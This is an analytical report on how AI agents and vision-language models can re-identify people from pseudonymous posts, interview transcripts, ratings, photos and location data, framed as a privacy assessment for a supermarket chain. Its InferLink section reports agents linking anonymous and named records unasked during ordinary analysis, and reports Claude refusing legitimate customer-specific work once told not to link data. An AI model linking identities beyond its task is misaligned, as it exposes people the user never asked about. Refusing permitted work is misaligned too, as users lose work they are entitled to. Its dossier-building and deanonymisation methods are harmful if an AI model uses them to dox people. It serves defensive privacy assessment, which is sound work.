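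### What the tests found

The agent described in section one correctly named 226 of 338 Hacker News users and gave 25 wrong names. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name. Lermen and colleagues estimate that the same work would take a human investigator hours.

The agent did less well on two small groups of Reddit users. Of 25 people who posted in academic forums, it named 13 correctly and five wrongly (72% precision). Of 36 people who had asked for career advice on a software engineering forum, it named nine correctly and one wrongly. Lermen and colleagues think the career posts revealed less because many of them discussed software work in general terms, without mentioning employers or projects.

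The researchers also ran the pipeline in the other direction, from a known person to that person's pseudonymous account. They took 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, and searched for the owners among about 89,000 active Hacker News accounts. Two further tests used Reddit. One split each person's comments into an earlier and a later half, a year apart. The other compared what people wrote in the main film forum with what they wrote in five smaller ones.

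| Test (2026) | People searched for | Candidate pool | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | 987 | about 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% |
| Reddit histories, split by date | 5,000 | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% |
| Reddit film comments, split by forum | 9,781 | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% |

On the LinkedIn test, a version of the old Netflix program found 0.1% of people at 99% precision, which is about one person. To run it, the researchers had to reduce each person to 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as a programming language or an employer. The program is a weak baseline for a system that can read prose. Vector search without reasoning, a fairer baseline, found 4.4%.

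The 45.1% figure is imprecise. It means about 445 correct names, and 99% precision allows only about four wrong ones, so one or two additional confident mistakes would change the result a lot. Lermen and colleagues' analysis of pool sizes gives 33.0% for the same precision and the same 89,000 accounts. A safer estimate is that the pipeline finds between a third and a half of these people at that precision.

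The film test was much harder because the pipeline had only film titles, estimated ratings and dates. Recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for the nearly half of users who had mentioned just one film in both places, and 48.1% for the 241 who had mentioned at least ten. People who write about a single subject are therefore fairly safe at first, but they become easier to identify as they post more.

### Larger pools, and people who are not in them

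Lermen and colleagues repeated the LinkedIn test with pools of different sizes. The table shows recall at 90% precision.

| Accounts in the pool | Vector search alone | Search and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47.6% | 68.3% |
| 10,000 | 40.3% | 63.2% |
| 89,000 | 26.6% | 55.2% |
| 1 million (extrapolated) | 12.1% | 45.1% |
| 100 million (extrapolated) | 0% | 27.4% |

With reasoning, recall falls by about nine percentage points each time the pool grows tenfold. The fitted line is 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(pool size), which gives 45.1% for a million accounts. It fits the measured pools well, but a pool of 100 million would be over a thousand times larger than the largest of them. The measured pools also contained only Hacker News users, while a pool of 100 million would contain many people who look nothing like programmers. They might be easy to rule out, in which case the attacker would do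 better than the line predicts. For the Reddit histories, Lermen and colleagues extrapolate to about 35% at a million accounts and warn of large margins of error.

Everyone in these tests had a match in the pool. To test what happens when most people do not, Lermen and colleagues added 5,000 Reddit users whose second half was not in the pool and calculated precision for different shares of people with a match. They report at least 9% recall at 90% precision even if only one person in 10,000 has a match.

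The 5,000 test users are too few to establish that result. If an attacker searches for a million people, 100 of whom have a match, a recall of 9% gives nine right names, so 90% precision allows only one wrong name. But a single wrong name among the 5,000 test users would mean about 200 per million, so the result must come from a threshold at which none of them produced one. Zero errors in 5,000 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about three in 5,000. At that rate, the attacker would get about 600 wrong names along with the nine right ones, and precision would be under 2%. The test shows that a few people remain easy to match with high confidence, but it can't show that such an attack stays precise when almost nobody has a match.

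### The Anthropic interviews

The published case closest to the supermarket's transcripts is a set of 1,250 interviews that Anthropic released in December 2025 after removing some details. An AI interviewer had asked people, 125 of them scientists, how they use AI at work.

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used a model to select the 24 interviews in which scientists discussed published work. An agent then searched for the publications. It rated its match "very high" for seven interviews, and Li accepted six of them after comparing the methods, results, timelines and teams by hand. An attempt took about four minutes and cost less than half a dollar.

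A matching publication does not always identify the interviewee, because a paper with five authors leaves five candidates. Some of the matches were theses or dissertations, which have one author. The six matches are 25% of the 24 interviews that Li searched for and about 5% of all 125 scientists.

The interviewer's questions drew out much of the information that put participants at risk. It asked each scientist to describe a recent project from the first idea to the final output, then asked follow-up questions that drew out more. Some participants criticised colleagues, admitted to doubts about their technical skills or described uses of AI that a journal might forbid. The risk also grows after release. The seventh scientist's project was probably still under review, and its publication would make the interview easier to match to that scientist.

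Li's six matches remain unconfirmed because nobody outside the study knows who the participants were. Lermen and colleagues identified nine of the 125 scientists in the same data and gave the same caveat. Ko and colleagues also counted six, but cannot tell whether they are the same people Li matched, because neither they nor Li published names.

Wen and Li had an agent search the web for all 1,250 participants, and their results show how unreliable a single confident answer can be. On the first pass, the agent reported high confidence for 124 transcripts. It named a person for 61 of them, but it had found only Anthropic's dataset for 60 and a business for three. When Wen and Li reran the 60, the agent named a person for 11. They then ran the 72 transcripts with a named person up to four times each and kept a name only if the agent gave it at least three times, which left 42. Another version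 of the test, in which the instructions did not mention identifying anyone, added one more, for a total of 43 (3.4%).

Repetition removes lucky guesses but not mistakes that the agent makes every time. Li's manual comparison is stronger evidence, especially for a thesis with a single author. The best confirmation comes from a different dataset. Ko and colleagues gave an agent 30 masked ChatGPT conversations from their own group of at most 12 users. It named one person, and they confirmed the name against the group's membership. One case in 30 conversations is weak evidence of how often this would happen.

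Li reported the problem to Anthropic the day after the release and suggested withdrawing the data, at least temporarily. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to having their raw transcripts published, and that it had advised them not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the interviewer had told people in the general workforce group that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". As of 8 January 2026, Anthropic had clarified the description of the dataset but done nothing more.

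### Linking that nobody asked for

Agents can also do what the Netflix program did, without a program written for the task. Ko and colleagues drew 1,000 subscribers at random from the Netflix data and gave an agent a few of one subscriber's ratings, with the stars off by up to one and the dates by up to 21 days. With eight ratings, both OpenAI's GPT-5 and the old program found the right record about 99% of the time. With two, GPT-5 found it 79.2% of the time. The old program found it 56.0% of the time when it allowed dates to be off by 14 days, and 60.2% when it allowed 21 days, the largest error in the dates.

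The score counts right answers, with no penalty for wrong ones. The old program gives no answer when no record stands out, so part of GPT-5's lead may come from guessing in those cases. The advantage also depends on the model. Claude 4.5 averaged 53.3% with two ratings, and its results varied widely between samples. With four or more ratings, all the methods scored above 90%. The agents mainly removed the need for skill, because they worked from general instructions in plain English, whereas researchers had to design the old program's weights and tolerances by hand.

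Ko and colleagues also returned to the AOL searches. They discarded users who seemed to have searched for their own names, and chose 40 histories that kept mentioning the same places, jobs or interests. An agent proposed names, and the researchers could corroborate ten of them from public sources. Because they chose these histories for their rich clues, the result doesn't mean that a quarter of all AOL users could be identified. AOL withdrew the file in 2006, but people in it are still being identified 20 years later.

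The InferLink benchmark tests whether agents link records when the user has asked for something else. Each case has two invented tables of ten people, one with identities and one without, and exactly one person appears in both. In one case, the first table lists purchases by named customers and the second is an anonymous log of product reviews. The user asks whether people who write reviews spend more in the long run. In other versions, the user explicitly asks the agent to find the customer who is in both tables, or to find a particular customer in the anonymous log.

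| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | 25–50% | 0–25% | 70–80% |
| Find anyone who is in both tables | 40–65% | 80–90% | 85–100% |
| Find a particular customer | 60–80% | 65–95% | 95–100% |

The figures give the share of cases in which the agent linked the right two records. Each range covers three kinds of clue, with 20 cases per kind. GPT-5 was clearly able to link the records but mostly did not do so during ordinary analysis.

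The tables are tiny, and a real dataset would contain many near-duplicates. The tasks also need information from both tables, so matching the records is an obvious way to do them. This is a worry even for well-meaning organisations. If the chain's personnel department gives an agent the anonymous survey and the staff records and asks why morale has fallen, the agent may work out who wrote what while answering.

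Ko and colleagues then added a standing instruction not to link people across the datasets. Claude 4.5's linkage rate in ordinary analysis fell from 77% to 7%, and it still completed 92% of the tasks, down from 97%. When the request concerned a particular customer, however, its completion rate fell from 99% to 45%, because it also refused legitimate work. Such an instruction can prevent accidents inside the chain but does not stop outsiders, who would not include it.

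### Whether the results carry over

The Hacker News users were not trying to hide their identities, so they were easier to find than many pseudonymous writers. CyberScoop, a computer security news site, reports that the researchers avoided using real anonymous posters for ethical reasons.

Lermen and colleagues answer that the attack worked across many set-ups. This is only a partial answer, because the set-ups used different websites and methods but nearly everyone in them wrote a lot in public. For example, the test that split Reddit histories by date included only accounts with at least 200 comments over three years or more.

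The researchers' claim about effort holds up better. Daniel Paleka, one of the researchers, told CyberScoop that if you rely on nobody spending hours or days investigating you, "this security model is now broken". That is true of people whose identifying details are already on the web, since they were protected only by how hard those details were to find and connect. People who never gave such details away are still protected, because the details aren't there to find.

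The interview results are probably the best guide for the chain's customers, because those participants had not linked their transcripts to anything. The re-identification rates in the interviews were about 5% and 7% for scientists and 3.4% for all participants. Wen and Li's rate was higher for scientists than for the general workforce, who are more like supermarket customers.

A second doubt is about how the text was anonymised. A language model deleted personal websites, usernames and links to people's own code, and replaced the names of projects they had founded with general descriptions. It kept employers, universities, local businesses and the names of colleagues. Stricter editing would have made the attack harder, and a careful pseudonymous writer might never have mentioned an employer. The model may also have missed some direct identifiers, and outsiders cannot check, because Lermen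 and colleagues withheld the data to protect the people in it. But their rules are, if anything, stricter than deleting only names and addresses, so this doubt gives the supermarket little reason to think its release is safe.

Memorisation is harder to dismiss, because the models had probably read Hacker News and Reddit during training and may have recognised some people instead of working out who they were. Lermen and colleagues reply that memory alone would not explain why more reasoning improved the results. Later evidence weakens this reply, because more reasoning also helped the models that Desai and colleagues tested without web access. With the search tool switched off, the open models that Wen and Li tested named 15% to 28% of the people in their synthetic interviews.

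Lermen and colleagues also argue that the threat is the same wherever the model got its information. That is true for a well-known forum user, but the source matters a lot for the supermarket. Its customers are mostly absent from the training data, so the rates from Hacker News are probably too high for them. Memorised training data cannot explain the InferLink results, because Ko and colleagues invented the records, so agents can link people by inference alone, at least in small tables.

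### A test with interviewees

The chain can check whether the agent has named the right people, which the studies of Anthropic's data could not do, because it knows whom it interviewed. Customers who volunteer for the test answer the same questions as everyone else, and the chain edits their transcripts in the same way. The assessor then runs an agent with web search on each transcript several times and asks the volunteers which names are right. The assessor should delete any other name, because it belongs to a stranger.

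The volunteers need to have about as much information about them online as the other interviewees do. A group of councillors and small-business owners would make the release look riskier than it is, and a group of pensioners might make it look safer. The assessor should also record which answers the agent used in its searches. In Anthropic's interviews, these answers often came from the opening exchange about the person's work, which a study of shopping habits may not need.

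A small test can easily miss the problem. If the true rate were 3.4%, as in Wen and Li's count, a test with 30 volunteers would identify nobody about 35% of the time. The test would need about 86 volunteers for a 95% chance of identifying at least one.

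## Combining weak clues across images, text and places

Each test so far has used one signal, but somebody who holds the supermarket chain's footage, location traces and interview transcripts can look for the one person who fits clues from all three.

### The arithmetic of combined clues

Suppose the chain's city has a million inhabitants and an attacker knows four things about a shopper, each true of one inhabitant in fifty. The first clue leaves 20,000 other people, the second 400, the third 8 and the fourth an average of 0.16, so the chance that nobody else fits all four is about 85%.

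Each clue divides the number of remaining candidates by fifty, so a larger population gives little protection. In a country of 50 million, a fifth clue of the same kind brings the expected number of other matches back to 0.16.

This calculation assumes that the clues are independent, so that knowing one doesn't help predict the others. Real clues often overlap. Suppose the shopper works at the university hospital, is often on the road before 6 a.m., lives in the district next to the hospital and rides a cargo bike. Each clue applies to one inhabitant in fifty, but the first three overlap because hospital staff tend to start early and live near work.

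| Clue | Others left if the clues are independent | Share among people who fit the clues above | Others actually left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works at the hospital | 20,000 | 1 in 50 | 20,000 |
| On the road before 6 a.m. | 400 | 1 in 5 | 4,000 |
| Lives next to the hospital | 8 | 1 in 10 | 400 |
| Rides a cargo bike | 0.16 | 1 in 50 | 8 |

The overlap leaves fifty times as many people, and an attacker who picks one of the nine matches at random is right 11% of the time. Clues that rarely occur together leave fewer people. If only one person in 500 in that district rode a cargo bike, the last clue would leave 0.8 other people instead of 8.

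Overlap probably also explains why combining body-recognition models helped so little in the earlier tests. The models all used the same pictures, and the best combination Yao and colleagues found beat the best single model by only one to four percentage points.

Clues can also be wrong. If the attacker gets each of the four independent clues right 90% of the time, all four are right in only 66% of cases, and a search that requires all four to match misses the shopper in the others. Accepting anybody who matches at least three raises the chance of keeping the shopper to 95%, but also lets in about 32 other people. With six clues, accepting anybody who matches at least five gives an 89% chance of keeping the shopper and lets in an average of 0.02 other people. An attacker can therefore make up for unreliable clues by collecting a few more.

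### What general models add

Someone first has to extract the clues from the material in a form that software can compare. The earlier attacks needed a separate system for each signal, such as a gait network for walks and a classifier for location traces. A vision-language model, which reads pictures as well as text, can describe many kinds of material in words. It might list a hospital lanyard and a choir folder from a photo, and a laboratory job and a choir from a transcript. A language model can then compare the two descriptions. General models do not replace the gait network, because words describe a person's walk poorly.

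*MultiPriv* (2025) tested more than 50 vision-language models on 36 kinds of personal detail, in Chinese and English. It concluded that the risk comes mainly from the models' reasoning, which lets them connect details across images and text, rather than from perception alone.

In Ko and colleagues' Netflix test, when a few candidates fit two noisy film ratings almost equally well, GPT-5 more often separated them by small hints, such as how close the dates were, while Claude 4.5 often left several candidates unresolved. In the AOL searches, one user's profession, region and affiliations were not enough on their own to identify anyone, but only one person in public records matched all of them.

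### Where a photograph was taken

Several recent studies asked models where a photo was taken. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models after removing the photos' metadata, such as stored coordinates. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared general models with systems built for the task. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) measured the risk for unprotected photos before testing a protection.

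| Photos | Number | Model | Placed within 1 km | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to social-media posts | apparently 100, from a set of 1,000 | GPT-4.1 | 61% | Grainge and colleagues |
| From Flickr, worldwide | 3,000 | GPT-4.1 | 19.1% | Grainge and colleagues |
| From Flickr, worldwide | 4,536 | Gemini-3.8-Flash | 24.3% | Jiang and colleagues |
| From Flickr, worldwide | 4,536 | GPT-6.1-Sol | 17.2% | Jiang and colleagues |
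| Part of DoxBench, a privacy test set | apparently 30 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 23.3% | *Hiding in Plain Sight* |
| Part of DoxBench | apparently 30 | GPT-5 | 20.0% | *Hiding in Plain Sight* |

The two entries marked "apparently" are inferred from the scores. On the social-media set, all 25 models scored whole percentages, which would be very unlikely with 1,000 photos. If the set has 100 photos, the true rate behind the 61% score could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 70%. The DoxBench percentages are all multiples of one-thirtieth.

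About 85% of the photos in the social-media set contained readable text, such as a sign, which probably explains much of the gap between 61% and 19%. Ordinary street views were much harder to locate, and the best model placed only 11.6% of 500 such photos within 100 km. Captions also help an attacker. In *AI Knows Where You Are*, Wang, Shao and Kim (2025) tested models on Korean street views and found that a revealing caption raised accuracy substantially, and that the type of input mattered more than the size of the model.

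The median error was 3.1 km for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.3 km for GPT-5 on the small DoxBench sample. In a city with 4,000 people per square kilometre, about 350,000 people live within 5.3 km of a point, so a guess with that error rules out only about two-thirds of a city of a million. A guess within 1 km leaves about 12,600 people, or one in 80 of the city's residents. That is a stronger clue than any in the table above if the person took the photo near home. If the photo also has a date, it gives one of the few points needed to single out a person's location trace.

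Jiang and colleagues found that the specialised systems partly recognised the photographer instead of the place. One of them, GeoRanker, finds similar photos in a database and uses their locations. With the original database, it placed 32.7% of the Flickr photos within 1 km of their true location, but only 12.1% after the researchers removed every other picture by the same accounts. Removing the same number of pictures, made up of the test photos themselves and random others, lowered the figure only to 25.1%.

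This flaw in the benchmark is also useful evidence for a privacy assessor. A simpler system copies the location of the most similar picture in the database. For 568 of the test photos, that picture came from the same account, and the system was within 1 km for 78% of them. When it had to use the most similar picture by somebody else, the figure was 5%. People who have already published photos with locations are therefore easier to locate from new ones. The test did not measure how often somebody could link an unsigned photo to the account behind it, but the results suggest that cameras and shooting habits leave some trace.

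### What photographs reveal about a person

Photos also contain clues about the people who take them. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) introduced a test set of 2,510 images from 251 people, about ten each. Each person is labelled with 12 attributes, including age, sex, health and personality. The paper concluded that models can build detailed profiles from collections of ordinary pictures.

Some of these attributes help an attacker find a name more than others. Age, sex and job appear on staff pages and in directories and news stories, so an attacker can check them. A guess that somebody is anxious may hurt that person if it gets out, but an attacker can't use a public list to look people up by anxiety.

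Weak attributes combine like the four clues above. Suppose the photos place the shopper's home within 1 km (one person in 80) and show her sex (one in two), her age to within ten years (one in eight) and her job (one in 100). If all four guesses are right and independent, about eight other people in the city match all four. If a picture from a choir rehearsal adds a clue that fits one person in 40, the expected number of others drops to 0.2.

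### Tests that combine several signals

No published test appears to combine gait, clothing, place and text for the same people. The closest is *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026), in which 465 participants installed an app that could read, with permission, their contacts, calendar, current location and ten photos. Models then inferred sensitive facts from the data each participant had let the app read.

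The inferences were often accurate and invasive, and extended to people in the participants' social circles. Even a contact list was revealing, because people often note beside a name where they met the person, such as on a dating app. Radway and colleagues expect real data companies to do better, since they have more computing power. But the study tested what the app could learn about a known phone owner, not whether anyone could identify an unnamed one.

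The lack of a joint test matters because one release can make up for a weakness in another. Suppose the woman in the red coat from the clothing test is in the shop at 10:30 on a Saturday with 39 other shoppers, and eight of the 40 use the chain's app. If she is one of the eight, her location trace has one of eight codes. Clothing software loses her when she returns in a blue jacket, but her app code stays the same. An attacker can look up when each of the eight codes was in the shop again. If each code made three more visits, with 40 shoppers present each time, gait software has to search about 960 shopper visits instead of the month's 27,000 others. If the software finds her, the attacker has probably also found her code, and so her home and workplace.

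The chain can test this with volunteers who use the app, shop under the cameras and give an interview. The assessor should attack each release alone, then in pairs, then all together, and record how many more volunteers each step identifies. As a control, the assessor can repeat the joint attack after shuffling the releases, so that one volunteer's trace is paired with another's footage. Any gain that remains after shuffling does not come from combining one person's clues.

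### Dossiers on people whose names are known

A clue can identify someone only if there is other data to match it against, so the risk also depends on how much outside data exists about each person. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues measured this in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, published on 1 December 2026. Their agent starts from a person's name and a detail that distinguishes them from others with the same name, then writes a dossier from sources that anyone can query online, some of them paid.

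According to a Russian news report on the study, *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026), the agent wrote dossiers on about 140 consenting volunteers, and 89 of them read theirs in full and answered questions about it. The average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photos and cost about $100. The readers rated its accuracy at 8.2 out of 10, and about 80% found at least one fact they thought extremely hard to discover. They estimated that a person would need a median of 30 hours to do the same work.

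Some findings came from combining facts that revealed nothing on their own. The agent compared the dates of one volunteer's relationships and found that two overlapped, which revealed an affair. It worked out another volunteer's home address from the family's email domain, though the volunteer did not think the address was recorded anywhere online.

The participants' figure of 30 hours is a guess, and most of them do not investigate people for a living. A separate comparison with professionals is better evidence. The researchers hired three investigators and gave them and the agent 88 questions about the families, relationships and homes of seven volunteers. The investigators could use their usual tools, including paid databases and AI. They spent about four hours per person and answered 55% of the questions correctly, at an average cost of $284. The agent also reached 55% for $16, and it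 reached 78% for $70.

The comparison is small and somewhat unfair to the investigators, who could not interview anybody or visit a place. The agent also makes mistakes, and almost 97% of the readers found at least one error in their dossier. A close check of 20 dossiers found that about 3% of the statements were false. These figures are consistent, because at that rate a dossier with only 115 statements would have a 97% chance of containing an error. In one case the agent mistook a family cat with a Facebook page for the volunteer's sister. Readers judged that 13% of the false statements could cause serious harm, according to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese account of the study.

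These figures show how much an attacker can learn about each candidate, not how often somebody could identify a nameless record, because the agent starts from a name. If a transcript narrows the speaker down to 40 laboratory workers, an attacker could compile a dossier on each for $100, or $4,000 in total, and compare them with the transcript. Dossiers on a city of a million people would cost $100 million, so the attacker still needs other clues to get to a short list. The chain can make that harder by releasing fewer clues.

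### The practical-obscurity argument

Lermen and colleagues concluded that practical obscurity no longer protects pseudonymous users, and Paleka and colleagues extend the conclusion to people in general. Their argument has three steps:

1. Most people were safe because investigating them cost more than it was worth to anyone.
2. AI agents have cut that cost.
3. Most people are therefore less safe than they were.

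Courts have long accepted that gathering public facts about a person can interfere with privacy. In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ordered Google to remove from its results a public 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debt. US courts treat long-term collection of somebody's movements as a search under the Constitution, even though anybody could have seen each movement. Still, the effort needed to identify someone never protected everyone. Data brokers and face-search services existed before AI agents, and a celebrity or a suspect was always worth 30 hours of somebody's time. Other people were safe regardless of effort, because the fact needed to identify them was not online.

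For the second step, the evidence that the agent cuts costs is strong, but the evidence for how much is weaker. The eighteenfold saving is based on seven people and leaves out the cost of checking the agent's answers. If the attacker pays an investigator the study's average rate of $72 an hour for two hours of checking, the total rises from $16 to $160 and the saving shrinks to less than twofold. A stalker or scammer may not bother to check, but a newspaper or employer that fears being wrong would have to. The falling cost therefore helps careless attackers most, and it exposes people to false accusations as well as true ones.

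The conclusion holds for people who were protected by the cost of investigating them. Someone willing to spend $200 would not have paid an investigator about $2,160 for 30 hours of work, but could pay $100 for a dossier. People whose details are not online remain protected, but there may be fewer of them than it seems, because relatives, employers and clubs also publish facts about them. The agent identified one volunteer's father, which she had not expected because neither of them had ever publicly written that they were related. Adding false details seems to help little. One volunteer planted several, including a fictional girlfriend, and the agent reported that somebody was deliberately obscuring the record. Only the girlfriend detail had any effect, which was to make the agent use 5% more of its budget.

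It is harder to tell whether AI has made new things possible or only made old ones easier. The agent answered 15 questions that none of the three investigators had answered. This may reflect a difference in capability, but the investigators might have found the same answers with more time. They had about four hours per person, while the volunteers thought a full dossier would take 30. Ko and colleagues' Netflix test offers somewhat better evidence, since the old program had no time limit and GPT-5 still found more people from two ratings, though some of its lead may come from guessing.

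A lower price alone raises the risk for the supermarket chain, because its promise covers everyone in the release. An investigator who spent four hours on each of the 1,000 people who shop there on one day would need about two years of full-time work, at a cost of $284,000. The agent would answer as many questions about them for $16,000.

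## Turning test results into a measure of risk

Suppose the software correctly identifies 19 of 70 volunteers in the gait test. That score depends on who the volunteers were, how many candidates the software chose from and whether every volunteer had a match among them. The chain's promise applies to thousands of customers who weren't in the test. To judge the risk to those customers, the assessor has to estimate how many of them an attacker could find at all and how accuracy changes as the number of candidates grows.

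### The share of people who can be found

A person is findable if the attacker's candidate pool includes them. Most benchmarks make everybody findable, but in the supermarket example in section one only 100 of the 1,000 shoppers were. Lermen and colleagues derive a formula for what this does to precision. It uses the findable share, written π, and three rates:

- Recall is the share of findable people whom the attacker names correctly.
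- The false match rate is the share of findable people to whom the attacker gives somebody else's name.
- The false alarm rate is the share of unfindable people to whom the attacker gives any name.

Precision = (π × recall) ÷ (π × recall + π × false match rate + (1 − π) × false alarm rate)

Precision is the number of correct names divided by the total number of names given. Two of the rates in the formula depend only on findable people and the third only on unfindable people, so a tester can measure each rate once and then calculate precision for any share of findable people.

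The table shows the expected results if an attacker tries to match a million nameless records, assuming a recall of 45% and a rate of 0.5% for each kind of error. Lermen and colleagues achieved about 45% recall at 99% precision when they matched LinkedIn profiles to forum accounts.

| Findable share | Findable people | Right names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |
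| One in 100 | 10,000 | 4,500 | 5,000 | 47.4% |
| One in 10,000 | 100 | 45 | about 5,000 | 0.9% |

The software is equally good in all three rows. A vendor could truthfully advertise 99% precision for a tool even if 99% of the names it gives in use are wrong.

Low precision does not make the findable people safe, because each still has a 45% chance of appearing on the attacker's list under the right name. The wrong names on the list make them harder to identify only if the attacker has no easy way to check. In the last row, about 110 people get a wrong name for each person who gets the right one, and an attacker who does not check may act against any of them. An assessor should therefore report the number of right names and wrong names per 1,000 people in the release, as well as precision.

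An attacker who expects few matches can also demand stronger evidence. If recall stayed at 45%, keeping precision at 90% with one findable person in 100 would require a rate of about one false alarm per 2,200 unfindable people. With one findable person in 10,000, it would require about one per 222,000. To be confident of either rate, a tester who sees no false alarms needs to have tested roughly three times that many unfindable people, which is 6,600 in the first case and 667,000 in the second, far more than in any volunteer test.

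The formula also assumes that the result for one record doesn't depend on which other records the attacker searches. Lermen and colleagues' strongest attack breaks this assumption because it ranks all the proposed matches against one another, so they applied the formula only to weaker versions of the attack.

The share of people who can be found depends on the outside data. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify the 33 scientists in the Anthropic interviews who had talked about their past research. Their agent appeared to name nine correctly, based on a manual check. That is 27% of the 33 but 7% of all 125 scientists in the release. The supermarket chain can estimate its own share by asking a random sample of interviewees what exists about them online. If seven out of 100 have a public profile that matches what they said, the share among all interviewees is probably between 3% and 14%.

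### From a small pool to a large one

Accuracy falls as the pool grows, at a rate that depends on the signal. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) offers a way to forecast this fall from small tests.

In the simplest attack, the attacker knows some details exactly and guesses at random among the people who share them. If three people share the details, each guess has a one in three chance of being right. The average of this chance over everyone in the pool is called correctness. In the table of six patients in section one, the published columns put everyone in a group of three, so correctness is 33%. For software that ranks candidates, correctness is the same as rank-1 accuracy.

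Correctness depends only on how many groups there are and how large they are. Rocher and colleagues describe the group sizes with a Pitman-Yor process, a family of probability distributions in which a few groups can be large while very many are tiny. It has two parameters, d and α, and gives the expected correctness in a pool of n people:

correctness(n) = 1/(n × d) × [ Γ(1+α) × Γ(n+d+α) ÷ (Γ(d+α) × Γ(n+α)) − α ]

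Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. With n = 1 the formula gives 100%, as it should. When d is between 0 and 1 and the pool is large, correctness falls roughly in proportion to n^(d − 1). Making the pool ten times larger reduces correctness to about 79% of its earlier value if d is 0.9, and to about 32% if d is 0.5.

To forecast an attack's accuracy, an assessor measures it at two or more pool sizes, fits the scaling law to the results and calculates the value for the real pool. Rocher and colleagues give the example of an attack that is 99% accurate among 100 people and 80% accurate among 1,000. Their model predicts about 21% accuracy among 10,000, whereas a straight line through the first two points, with pool size on a logarithmic scale, would predict 61%. Lermen and colleagues used such a line to project their attack's performance to 100 million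 accounts. They measured recall at 90% precision, to which the scaling law doesn't directly apply, but the example is still a good reason to distrust their projection.

Rocher and colleagues also tested the rule of thumb that 33 bits of information are enough to identify anyone on Earth, because 33 yes-or-no answers allow 8.6 billion combinations. The rule assumes that all combinations are equally common. In their model, 40 bits could identify people among the world's population with 99% or 45% accuracy, depending on how unevenly people are spread over the combinations.

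They checked the law against 476 measured accuracy curves. Each time, they fitted the model to a small part of the data and compared its forecast with the accuracy for the whole. The table gives the typical error in percentage points, based on the paper's supplement.

| Data | Full pool | Forecast from 10% of the pool | From 1% | From 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US census details | 3,061,692 | 4.1 | 6.7 | 20.1 |
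| Web browser settings | 5,463,165 | 7.0 | 10.5 | 12.3 |
| Times of phone calls | 319,507 | 1.4 | 12.4 | 48.0 |
| Phone location traces | 500,000 | 2.7 | 6.5 | 44.9 |
| Face photographs | 1,000,001 | 10.8 | 16.4 | 20.9 |
| Written texts | 500 | 10.8 | 24.7 | not tested |

The paper's headline error of 5.1 points for a tenfold extrapolation applies to exact matching, as with census details. For machine-learning attacks, which matter most here, the error was 10.2 points. Extrapolating from a 0.1% sample gave an error of 23.4 points, compared with 28.7 for picking a random number between zero and the last measured accuracy. The law is useful for a pool ten times larger than the test, rough for one a hundred times larger and close to worthless for one a thousand times larger. In nearly every comparison, it still beat the other curves researchers commonly fit.

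By that standard, the paper's forecast for face recognition is weak. Rocher and colleagues estimate that one system could pick the right person out of all 7.53 billion people on Earth from a single photograph 62% of the time. But they fitted the model to a million faces, about 0.013% of that population and well below the smallest fraction they tested.

The law also doesn't account for later improvements in software. Based on a 2021-era test with 500 authors, it predicts that recognising writers by style works poorly once the pool passes 100 to 1,000 people. But in Desai and colleagues' study, Claude Fable 5.2 picked the right reviewer from 3,672 names for 76% of the conference reviews. The forecast may have been right for the older software, but the newer model had also read much of what the candidates had published. The 476 curves included no gait or cross-camera data, so an assessor should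 check the law on a public gait dataset before using it for video.

In the staff survey, a test with 60 volunteers covers 3% of the 2,000 employees. For written texts, the typical error at that fraction is between 16 and 25 points, so if the forecast is 40%, the true figure could easily be 20% or 60%. With 200 volunteers, the error would be about 11 points.

The assessor can often avoid extrapolating by starting from a volunteer's emails and searching for that volunteer's comment among all 2,000 in the release, rather than starting from a nameless comment and searching among named employees. The pool then has its real size, although only the volunteers have revealed who they are. The same method works for footage and location traces. The assessor records only whether the top match is the volunteer's own record and discards the rest. This measures the risk from someone, such as a manager or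 a former partner, who is looking for a particular person. An attacker who wants to name everybody in the release needs a pool of named candidates, so the assessor still has to extrapolate for that attack.

### RAT-Bench: risk from the details that remain

Text has no fixed columns, so nobody can count how many people share a row. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead measures which personal details an attacker can still infer after software has anonymised a text. Older tests counted the share of identifiers that the software deleted, which treats a person's sex and exact birth date as equally important. Software can therefore score well on those tests and still leave the one detail that singles somebody out.

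The benchmark works as follows:

1. The researchers draw a person's record from US census data and pick five of nine indirect identifiers, such as birth date, state, occupation and marital status. They keep the record only if those five would let an attacker pick the right person from the US population with a probability above 0.9.
2. A language model writes a medical consultation, chatbot conversation or meeting transcript that contains the five details. In most versions it also contains an invented direct identifier, such as a phone number.
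3. Anonymisation software edits the text.
4. Another language model tries to infer the person's details from what is left.
5. If it recovers a direct identifier, the risk is 1. Otherwise the risk is the estimated probability of picking the right person from the population with the indirect identifiers it recovered.

A text counts as re-identified if the risk is above 0.2, meaning that fewer than five people are likely to share the recovered details. The threshold follows the common requirement of k = 5 for published health data. Suppose 200 men in a state share a birth date. If an attacker recovers only the state, sex and birth date, the risk is about 0.005. If the attacker also learns an occupation that one man in 100 has, about two other men still match and the risk is roughly 0.4, so the text counts as re-identified.

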